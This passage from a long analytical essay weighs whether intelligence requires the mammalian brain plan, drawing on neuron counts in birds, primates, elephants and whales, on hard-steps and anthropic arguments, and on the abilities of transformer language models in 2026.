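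When tool use is excluded, the larger-brained animals lose their advantage. They led by about half a point on social dynamics, but the smaller-brained animals led by half a point on navigation and by slightly less on care of young. In one comparison of a monkey with a bird, the small-brained owl monkey led the large-brained macaw by 1.5 points on navigation, which clearly went against the prediction.

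The tool-use result is doubtful. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and treated both as non-users, but grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Both animals are warier of unfamiliar objects than the other two, and researchers have watched them less than they have watched squirrel monkeys. A difference in boldness or in hours of observation could therefore look like a difference in intelligence. AI Impacts also acknowledges that comparing a behaviour with its absence may have exaggerated the gap.

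It is also unclear how well untrained people can judge an animal's intelligence from a written summary. AI Impacts defends the method by analogy with humans. In one experiment, strangers rated people's intelligence after watching a short video of each person reading aloud, and the ratings correlated at 0.38 with test scores. But people have a lifetime of experience with other people and almost none with owl monkeys. In an earlier version of the survey, six people who knew more about the subject gave a similar ranking, but one of them was McCaslin, who had written the descriptions.

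Birds keep a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, so matching the animals on total neurons still left a large difference there. By published counts, the macaw has about 1.9 billion pallial neurons and the squirrel monkey 1.3 billion, while the grey parrot has 850 million and the owl monkey 440 million. If intelligence depends on pallial neurons, both birds had an advantage, and a tie would suggest that the monkeys performed somewhat better per neuron. With only four genera, the study can rule out a huge advantage for either design but not a moderate one.

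### Larger comparisons

In 2007, Robert Deaner, Karin Isler and others compared how well different measures of brain size predict cognitive ability across primates. They took their estimates of ability from an earlier analysis, which had combined many laboratory experiments into one estimate for each of about two dozen genera. Absolute brain size predicted these estimates best, while EQ and other measures corrected for body size did poorly. Neocortex size predicted them no better than whole-brain size. The team didn't count neurons, but in primates the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to brain mass, so neuron numbers could explain the result equally well.

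Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested a much wider range of animals, 567 individuals from 36 species, on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researcher then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal must go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other task, an animal repeatedly finds food under one cup, then sees the researcher move the food to another cup and must not return to the first. Absolute brain volume again predicted success best, and much better than brain volume corrected for body mass.

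MacLean's team described the two tasks as tests of self-control. In *The comparative science of “self-control”*, Beran (2015) doubted that they reveal how self-control evolved. The term usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, whereas these tasks only require an animal to hold back an unhelpful movement.

The sample was also mostly primates (23 of 36 species). *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that brain size was significantly related to performance only among monkeys and apes. There was no evidence of a relation among other mammals (p = 0.71).

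Only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 25 birds from that genus. Ravens, with brains of 14.5 cubic centimetres, succeeded on every trial, as had chimpanzees, with brains of 368. Jackdaws, with brains of 5 cubic centimetres, averaged 97 per cent, slightly better than bonobos and gorillas. Absolute brain size still predicted performance well among the ten bird species with results, but it clearly fails when birds are compared with apes.

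Neuron counts explain part of this. A chimpanzee's brain has about 25 times the volume of a raven's but only about six times as many pallial neurons. Herculano-Houzel later found that success on the cylinder task rises with the number of pallial neurons across birds and primates, although her analysis didn't account for how closely the species are related. Ravens and chimpanzees both had perfect scores despite the sixfold difference in neurons, most likely because the task is too easy to separate them.

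Many parrots have large numbers of pallial neurons, and parrots will wait longer than most animals for a better reward. But in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*, four parrot species did much worse than the crows on the cylinder task and improved with practice. As the paper's title suggests, either pallial neurons don't guarantee this kind of restraint or the task measures something else. It could plausibly be measuring experience with transparent objects. Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had all lived with such objects, and several of the species that MacLean's team tested also improved from trial to trial.

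The best evidence about neurons themselves comes from wild birds. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) combined neuron counts for 111 species with more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. They left out owls, which are nocturnal and hard to observe, and analysed 99 species with a method that accounts for relatedness. Species with more neurons innovated more, even after the team accounted for body mass. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation well, the number in the cerebellum somewhat less well, and the number in the brainstem least well. The link was clearest for new techniques, which probably demand more than trying a new food.

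Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because density tends to be highest in small brains with few neurons. This is evidence against any measure of processing capacity that gives density much weight, at least in birds.

Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, consider Sol's study the only one so far to relate cognition to actual neuron counts while properly accounting for how closely species are related. They caution that its result may not extend beyond birds or beyond feeding. Comparisons within a species, where brain design hardly varies, have given mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests, but researchers found no similar effect in laboratory mice. In humans, indirect estimates of neuron numbers correlate moderately with intelligence, and the correlation differs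 between men and women.

### Elephants and whales

Most of an African elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cortex has 5.6 billion, slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's and about a third of the human number, so ranking species by cortical neurons alone places elephants roughly where their behaviour seems to.

If researchers prefer cortical counts because those counts rank humans first, it is circular to cite human superiority as evidence that cortical neurons determine intelligence. Sol's finding that birds' pallial neuron numbers predicted innovation better than their cerebellar numbers provides some independent support. But cerebellar numbers also helped predict innovation, and the cerebellum contributes to thought in humans. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, whereas elephants have 45. Herculano-Houzel's group proposes that neurons beyond the usual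 ratio serve sensation and movement, perhaps control of the trunk. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that an elephant's extra neurons contribute nothing to its intelligence.

Whales and dolphins seemed for years to be a much more serious exception. Researchers estimated their cortical neurons by stereology, which involves counting cells in small samples from thin slices and scaling up to the whole cortex. The estimates were 12.8 billion neurons for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, compared with a human average of 16 billion. If the pilot whale figure is right, either these dolphins have abilities that nobody has noticed or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

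Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted again by dissolving the tissue, a method that team member Herculano-Houzel had helped invent. They counted the neurons in half the brain of one adult male and doubled the result. The cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate. For a cortex of that mass, the rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion and the primate rule predicts 36 billion. The cerebellum had another 54 billion neurons.

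The team blames the earlier figure on too small a sample. Eriksen and Pakkenberg, who produced it in 2007, examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Sample size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. The chance error in a random count of 215 is about 7 per cent (one divided by the square root of 215). Uneven density could make the error several times larger, but chance should produce underestimates as often as overestimates. The fourfold excess, along with even larger apparent excesses in porpoises and pilot whales, suggests that one of the methods has a consistent bias.

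Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the bias can't be in their count, because they found about as many non-neuronal cells as Eriksen and Pakkenberg had. But this check is weak. If the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, enough to explain the whole disagreement, the total of 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex would have been only about 7 per cent too high.

A better argument for the low figure is that it matches the pattern in the whale's hoofed relatives, although the same method produced those counts. The new minke count gives about 2,400 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and the old one would require about 11,300. An early direct count in fin whales falls between them, at 6,500 to 7,000 per milligram of cortex. At that density, the minke's grey matter would contain about 7.7 billion neurons, similar to the number in a great ape. The lower count is probably closer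 to the truth, but it comes from one animal, and nobody has yet repeated it on a dolphin. The figures of 4.7 billion for killer whales and 3 billion for short-finned pilot whales are predictions from the rule for hoofed mammals and whales.

If those predictions are right, large whales and dolphins have about as many cortical neurons as monkeys or elephants, and are not an exception. Even then, having the same number of neurons might not give them the same capacity. Minke whale neurons have shorter, less branched input fibres and fewer spines than giraffe neurons, and they contain a protein that helps produce heat. A whale's brain may use some of its energy to stay warm in cold water.

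### The neurons of *Tyrannosaurus*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many neurons in its telencephalon as a baboon, which has about 3 billion in its cortex. From this she inferred that the dinosaur was long-lived and had flexible, monkey-like intelligence.

To estimate a dinosaur's neuron count from a fossil skull, a researcher must decide how much of the skull cavity the brain filled and which living animals' scaling rule to apply. Herculano-Houzel used the rule for birds because she judged that large meat-eating dinosaurs had brains as large for their body size as birds do. Caspar and colleagues objected in 2024 that the brain probably filled only part of the cavity, as in crocodiles, and that a rule for reptiles was more suitable.

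Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, provide equations that make it easy to see how much this choice matters. *N* is the number of neurons in the telencephalon and *M* is brain mass in grams:

Birds: log₁₀ *N* = 7.77 + 0.93 × log₁₀ *M*

Other reptiles: log₁₀ *N* = 7.25 + 0.80 × log₁₀ *M*

If the brain of *Tyrannosaurus* filled 31 per cent of the cavity, it weighed roughly 110 grams. The reptile equation then gives about 770 million neurons and the bird equation about 4.7 billion. Depending on the equation, the animal had either fewer neurons than a raven has in its pallium or more than a baboon has in its cortex. The assumed brain size matters much less, since a brain that filled 42 per cent of the cavity would raise the reptile estimate by only about a quarter.

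Gardner and colleagues preferred a method that also uses the position of *Tyrannosaurus* on the family tree. With the reptile rule, this method gave an estimate of 378 million neurons, with a 95 per cent interval from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. Even this wide interval leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use. *Tyrannosaurus* falls between living birds and other reptiles in relative brain size, so neither rule is clearly right.

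A third group, Jensen and colleagues, agreed that nobody can reliably count a dinosaur's neurons but criticised Caspar's team on other grounds. They argued that neuron counts are still the best brain-based guide to intelligence in living birds and mammals. They also relied on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which links warm-bloodedness to larger brains with more neurons. *Tyrannosaurus* was probably warm-blooded, so they would expect it to differ from a crocodile.

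In their reply of December 2025, Caspar and colleagues answered that the fossil record doesn't support such a link. Several lines of dinosaurs were probably warm-blooded from the Triassic onwards, yet kept small brains of the old reptilian shape for up to 150 million years. Among the major groups they reviewed, brains became markedly larger only in the lines close to birds and mammals and probably in pterosaurs, in some cases long after warm blood evolved. Fossil evidence of warm blood is disputed, but if Caspar and colleagues are right, a warm body didn't usually lead to a large brain, which weakens the case that energy was the main thing missing.

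They also withdrew their 2024 argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are no more intelligent, because the new minke whale count made the example unreliable.

Their remaining objection, which also applies to living animals, is that some of the relation between neuron numbers and intelligence may come from other effects of body size. Body mass accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in telencephalic neuron numbers among mammals, 90 per cent among primates and 60 per cent among birds, so a very large dinosaur could have had many neurons simply because of its size. Large animals also tend to live longer, which gives them more time to learn.

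### Why the correlation cannot rule out architecture

Within birds, and probably within primates, species with more pallial neurons tend to be more flexible and inventive. In comparisons between birds and primates, the number of pallial neurons explains the abilities of crows and parrots far better than brain size does. These findings are roughly what Cannell's view predicts, and they count against any theory that attributes primates' intelligence to a design that makes each neuron many times more useful.

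Neuron numbers correlate with intelligence only when researchers choose which neurons to count. An elephant's many cerebellar neurons don't make it more intelligent than a human, presumably because they are wired for other functions. If a pallial neuron contributes more to intelligence than a cerebellar one, then architecture matters, and counting only pallial neurons already takes it into account.

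Natural selection would also tend to produce the correlation even if most brain designs scaled badly. A lineage will usually keep adding neurons only if their benefits outweigh the energy they use. Lineages whose designs gained little from extra neurons would have kept small brains. The animals with many pallial neurons are therefore mostly those whose designs could use them, so comparing these animals is weak evidence about what would happen if a billion neurons were added to a lizard's brain.

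Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests why more neurons might help. A brain has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in, so each neuron has to help represent several. In a small brain the concepts interfere with one another, and learning to solve one problem can make the brain worse at another. More neurons reduce the overlap. This explanation is speculative, but if it is correct, extra neurons help only a brain that can already form useful concepts and search among them.

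Birds and primates evidently both have such brains. Their similar abilities at similar counts show that at least two arrangements of the pallium work well up to about 2 billion neurons. No bird has more than that. AI Impacts notes that flight may have kept bird brains small, or that larger brains may not have been useful in any bird's way of life, but also that the bird design may stop scaling at some point. The human cortex has about eight times as many neurons as a macaw's pallium, and we can't tell from living animals whether a bird's forebrain would still work as well at that size.

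## What a single evolutionary history can prove

Only one lineage on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, and everyone who studies its history belongs to it. This biases the evidence through an observation selection effect. However unlikely such intelligence was, anyone able to ask about it will find that it evolved in their own lineage. The same is true of everything that human intelligence depended on. If the mammalian brain plan was indispensable, humans would find it in their past even if evolution produced it on only one planet in a trillion.

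Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined this bias because several writers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably could too. They compared two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet, so that observation alone can't show which possibility is true.

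### Whether existing is evidence

What human existence shows about how easily intelligence evolves depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of a suitable kind. All evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so human existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as hard evolution, human existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No fossil or experiment could outweigh a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under the same rule, anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers should be certain that they exist.

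*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a different objection, made by Whitmire. People who treat life on Earth as uninformative give it a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, because it has already happened. Whitmire thinks they should use the probability it had beforehand, which is higher if life starts easily. By the same reasoning, human existence would be evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But if intelligence had not evolved on Earth, nobody would have been here to observe its absence.

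The type of brain humans have may also be weak evidence about other intelligent species. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a prisoner, Alice, who knows that she was born in Wales but has never learned the population of any country. If she initially considers every split of people between Wales and the United States equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4.

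The same arithmetic applies to brains. Suppose that all intelligent species in the universe have either layered or clustered forebrains, in unknown proportions. Observing that the human forebrain is layered then raises the probability that layered forebrains are the more common kind from 1/2 to 3/4. This is some support for the mammalian plan, but far too little to show that it is necessary.

### The hard-steps model

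The timing of human evolution may be better evidence than the fact that it produced intelligence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. Evolution and the aging of stars are separate processes, so he saw no reason for their timescales to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will often produce it late in their star's life. Carter concluded that human evolution had included one or more hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

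Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. Each step has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. Almost no planet completes the chain. On a planet that does, the *n* dates are spread like *n* points dropped at random into the window, because such small chances make early and late dates almost equally likely. The points divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length:

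average gap = *T* / (*n* + 1)

Step number *m* should therefore happen at about *mT*/(*n* + 1), and about *T*/(*n* + 1) should remain after the last step.

The difficulty of the individual steps doesn't appear in these formulas. Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, but in the successful ones the three hardest locks take about equally long. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 to 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. The dates can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

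*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) applies the model to Earth using a habitable window of about 5.7 billion years, which ends when the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Humans appeared after 4.56 billion years, about 80 per cent of the way through, so 1.14 billion years remain. Setting 5.7/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.14 gives *n* = 4. The model then predicts the following dates.

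| Step | Expected date (billion years ago) | A possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | Photosynthesis that releases oxygen (at least 2.9) |
| 2 | 2.3 | Cells with a nucleus (fossils from about 1.7) |
| 3 | 1.1 | Sexual reproduction (about 1.2) |
| 4 | 0 | Humans |

The match is less impressive than it looks. In a four-step chain with random timing, a typical step falls about a billion years from its expected date, so many other sets of events would fit as well.

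The number of steps is also uncertain. The chance that a successful planet completes *n* steps within the first 80 per cent of its window is 0.8ⁿ. This is 41 per cent for four steps, 21 per cent for seven and 7 per cent for twelve, so none of these step counts can be ruled out. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) gives a range of roughly three to nine. Watson prefers two or three, because he allows 1.5 billion years for slow changes to the planet, such as the build-up of oxygen, during which no further step could happen.

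But with a hundred hard steps, the probability would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. If the model is roughly right, the human brain can't be the product of a long series of inventions, each extremely improbable.

### Mammals and the neocortex as candidates

The usual lists of hard steps don't include the origin of mammals or of the neocortex. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) lists the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and the large human brain. But these lists are poor evidence that the neocortex was easy to evolve, because the steps were chosen to be well spaced in time, and the neocortex evolved close in time to the human brain.

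The model can show how awkward that closeness is. The neocortex evolved after the mammalian line split from that of birds and reptiles, about 320 million years ago. In a four-step chain that ends with humans, the other three steps fall at random within the preceding 4.56 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls within the last 320 million is

1 − (1 − 0.32/4.56)³ ≈ 0.20

It would therefore be somewhat surprising, but not very, if the neocortex was a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) argue in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps will tend to cluster towards the present if catastrophes can undo a step and affect complex life more than simple life. In that case, some hard steps from the last 500 million years may have gone unnoticed.

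Timing alone does not identify a hard step. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step must also have happened only once, depend on several genes and be essential for intelligence. If the neocortex is defined as a six-layered sheet, it meets the first two conditions, but ravens are intelligent without such a sheet, which makes it doubtful that the sheet is essential. If the neocortex is defined by its circuit, it may well be essential, but birds probably evolved that circuit too, in which case it did not evolve only once. The neocortex is a plausible hard step only if six layers matter for something that no bird can do, such as human-level language.

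### Rare, or only late

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how improbable four transitions were: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each, they started with possible average waiting times from minutes to ten billion billion years, giving every tenfold interval equal weight. They then updated these estimates using the known dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where all four happened in time.

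In the model, the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing the chain was 18 per cent before the update and 0.03 per cent after it. The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times, because humans would then have appeared much earlier. But we can't use them to distinguish a long waiting time from an extremely long one, for the same reason that Hanson's hardest locks look alike.

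The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit chosen for the waiting times. With a limit of 10 billion years, the model would give even odds that the chance of completing the chain is above 1 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unreasonably low because so little is known about these transitions. They may be right, but then the most extreme estimates of rarity come from ignorance about biology, not from the fossil record.

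Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. An event can look unique because the other lineages in which it happened died out and left no recognisable trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have filled the available niches, or changed the environment in ways that prevented others from succeeding. For example, the first bacteria to release oxygen through photosynthesis may have outcompeted any that began to evolve the ability later.

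They attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow development of the planet. To live somewhere permanently, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Fire in the open air needs about 88 per cent. So an air-breathing, fire-using species could have existed only in the last tenth of Earth's history, and humans don't look late within that period.

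Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this idea by assuming that the later transitions were impossible until conditions allowed them. Short waiting times became more plausible, but the probability that the chances were below one in a trillion was still over 60 per cent. A late start is therefore compatible with rarity, though this result again depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't refuted the hard-steps model. They offer an alternative, which astronomers could test by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars.

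Oxygen can't explain everything that happened after it became plentiful. Watson counts the traits that separate humans from other animals as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among human relatives, such as Neanderthals, whom modern humans may have driven to extinction. But Neanderthals shared nearly all of their ancestry with modern humans, so even if their intelligence was fully human-like, we would learn little from them about how easily such intelligence could have evolved in dinosaurs or octopuses.

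Even a correct estimate for the human route might not apply to intelligence in general, because the mammalian brain could be a rare accident without intelligence being rare. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that many separate routes, each very unlikely, can add up to a high chance that one of them succeeds. According to a letter in Inference, Charles Lineweaver thought, in his review of the 2021 paper, that estimates about Earth's transitions can't support any conclusions about other planets without some reason to expect the same transitions there.

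Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, a typical observer would probably have evolved by one of them. Alice reasons the same way in her cell. Because we have observed only one route, this argument gives modest support to the claim that no much easier routes exist.

### Animals that human observers did not need

The selection effect largely does not apply to traits outside the human line. For example, people would exist whether or not bats had evolved echolocation. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like Earth. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

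Clever birds and octopuses are useful evidence because human existence guarantees only that one successful brain design evolved among human ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom note that it doesn't guarantee a second one anywhere else. They concluded from octopuses, crows and elephants that it probably wasn't extremely hard for evolution to get from the earliest nervous systems to animals that use tools and learn flexibly. Elephants add little evidence about whether the mammalian plan was necessary, because they inherited it.

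The bias still applies to anything these animals share with humans. The small worm that was the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve. It may also have had less obvious traits that later made large brains possible in all three lineages. Similarly, the eyes of flies, octopuses and people evolved separately, yet all depend on light-sensitive proteins and a control gene that their common ancestor already had. Earth's geology and climate may also have been unusually favourable.

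These animals don't show that the last steps to human intelligence were easy, either. No bird or octopus has built up a culture as humans have, and their brain designs may not keep scaling. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in a 2003 book that evolution elsewhere would produce something like humans. He has since maintained that other animals will never match human abstraction and introspection, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*

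However, the absence of a second human-level species is hard to interpret. The first such species may prevent others from evolving by taking over their niche or driving them extinct. Observers would then usually find themselves alone even if the last steps to human-level intelligence were easy.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a case that we could not detect from evolutionary dates or from the existence of clever animals. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a few early designs can ever grow into human-level brains. Whichever design comes first fills the niches and keeps out its rivals, so most planets would be stuck with a poor one. On the lucky planets, later evolution would run at a normal pace, and several lineages might become intelligent by building on the same good design. In that case, evolution did have to discover a particular architecture before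 scaling could work, but it did so more than 500 million years ago, and the architecture was not specific to mammals.

### Two origins or one

A small calculation shows how much depends on what birds and mammals inherited. Suppose a suitable brain design is either easy to find, with a 50 per cent chance of evolving in a given lineage, or rare, with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

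Under self-sampling, the mammalian design doesn't change the odds, because human observers were bound to find a working design in their own ancestry. If birds evolved theirs independently, that result is 500 times as probable on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one (0.5 divided by 0.001). Even odds would then become 500 to 1 in favour of "easy", a probability of 99.8 per cent. Counting mammals as well would ignore the selection effect and give odds of 250,000 to 1.

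Let *q* be the probability that birds and mammals both inherited most of what matters from their common ancestor. If they did, birds would have the design whether it is easy to find or rare. The probability that birds have it is therefore *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) if the design is easy to find and *q* + 0.001(1 − *q*) if it is rare.

| Probability of shared inheritance (*q*) | Odds for "easy" against "rare" | Probability of "easy" |
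|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |

A 10 per cent chance of shared inheritance removes almost all the force of the evidence, because if the design is rare, inheritance explains clever birds far better than independent evolution does. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, including the assumption that *q* is the same on both hypotheses, but the effect would be similar for any very small chance of the design evolving independently under the "rare" hypothesis.

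Evidence from embryos and cell types suggests that birds and mammals inherited some of the parts and evolved much of the circuit separately, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each. For the later wiring, *q* is probably low, so the two origins are good evidence that evolution could find it fairly easily. For the older vertebrate forebrain, *q* is close to 1, so birds provide almost no information about how hard it was to find. Octopuses, which lack that forebrain, could provide some if their intelligence proves to be as broad.

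The calculation also treats birds as the only other lineage that had a chance. If there were 100 others, the rare hypothesis would still give about a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, so a single success would favour the easy hypothesis by only about 10 to 1. But on the easy hypothesis, about 50 of the 100 should have succeeded. A few clever groups among many would fit a chance of success per lineage between those two hypotheses, unless most lineages had the design but lacked the energy or the need to enlarge it. The four shifts in neuron packing raise the same question.

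### The argument from speed

Humans and chimpanzees separated 6 to 8 million years ago. A common argument is that this was too little time to redesign the brain, so most of the change must have been growth. Growth could account for the difference in neuron number, which AI Impacts puts at about threefold.

The argument works well against a long series of improbable inventions. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that probably at most one hard step has happened since the split. In the four-step example, the chance that another step fell within the 6 million years before the last one is about 0.4 per cent. But a redesign might have needed only one hard step. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers symbolic language as a candidate, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that language may have required an unlikely combination of gene variants, none useful alone.

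Counting six million years from the split with chimpanzees also understates how long such a step took if monkeys had already met the conditions for it. In that case, many primate lineages had been capable of the step for tens of millions of years before it happened in one of them. Starting at the split leaves out that time and so makes the step look more likely than it was.

If an evolutionary step happened very soon after it became possible, that would be evidence that the step was easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if life had appeared within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, its origin could not be extremely rare. To make the same inference about humans, we would need to know when they could first have evolved, and nobody knows that.

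Rapid growth also doesn't show that the original design was unimportant. If early primates already had a brain plan that scaled unusually well, as Patel's character believes, their descendants could have grown much more intelligent in a few million years without further redesign. Cannell would predict the same rapid growth even from a plan that most mammals share.

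## What artificial neural networks show

Evolution ran only once on Earth, but engineers can train an artificial neural network many times and change one part each time. They can also build learning systems unlike any animal. This lets them test some ideas about design and scale that they can't test in living animals, although networks learn under very different conditions than animals do.

### How a transformer compares with a brain

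Most large language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and others published in 2017. A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure. In the first half of a block, called attention, the network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. In the second half, a simple network transforms each token's list separately. After the last block, the transformer gives a probability for every possible next token. In training, a program slightly adjusts the network's connections to make the token that actually came next more likely. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding good answers and correct solutions.

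A transformer has no six-layered cortex, thalamus, hippocampus or basal ganglia. Its units pass on numbers rather than timed pulses. Signals travel only forwards through the network, but each token it produces is added to its input, which creates a slow kind of loop. Its connections normally stop changing when training ends, whereas an animal keeps learning. Zador told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers bear "very little resemblance to anything that I expect to find in the brain".

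Transformers also resemble the mammalian brain in some looser ways. A transformer repeats one basic unit many times, as Mountcastle thought the neocortex does. Attention sends information to different places depending on its content, roughly the job Cannell gave to the basal ganglia. Of the four features that Güntürkün and colleagues found in clever birds and mammals, a transformer has a large associative network and a temporary store (the text it is working on), and it gets a reward signal late in training. It has no obvious counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. Several of these resemblances would also hold for a bee's brain, so they don't make the transformer mammalian.

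### What models can do in late 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a finite answer. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools.

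In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore better evidence of what a machine can do without a mathematician directing it.

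*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested breadth with 50 unpublished research calculations from 11 areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team gave the problems to five AI agents without hints, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' own solutions. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

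Models can also complete very long software tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

A system could do all this and still be poor at learning anything new. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn with unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which designs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent. In one set of runs, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, partly because the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules.

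Systems that can do all this are generally intelligent, so general intelligence does not always require the mammalian brain architecture. But these systems don't settle whether an animal could have become generally intelligent without it.

### Learning from what mammals wrote

Someone who thinks the mammalian architecture was necessary can answer that language models got their abilities indirectly from mammals. The models learn from text that people wrote, so perhaps evolution had to produce a human brain before a machine could become intelligent in this way.

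This objection combines the claim that a generally intelligent system needs a mammalian architecture with the claim that it needs the products of mammalian brains, such as books, proofs and computer code. Language models refute the first claim and are consistent with the second. Similarly, a pocket calculator depends on people having worked out arithmetic, but that doesn't mean arithmetic requires neurons.

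The models certainly rely heavily on human work. When Chandra and colleagues cut off access to the web, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, including some that depend on formulas from specialist papers. The team infers that the models have memorised much of the research literature. Most of the problems also required adapting known techniques rather than inventing new ones.

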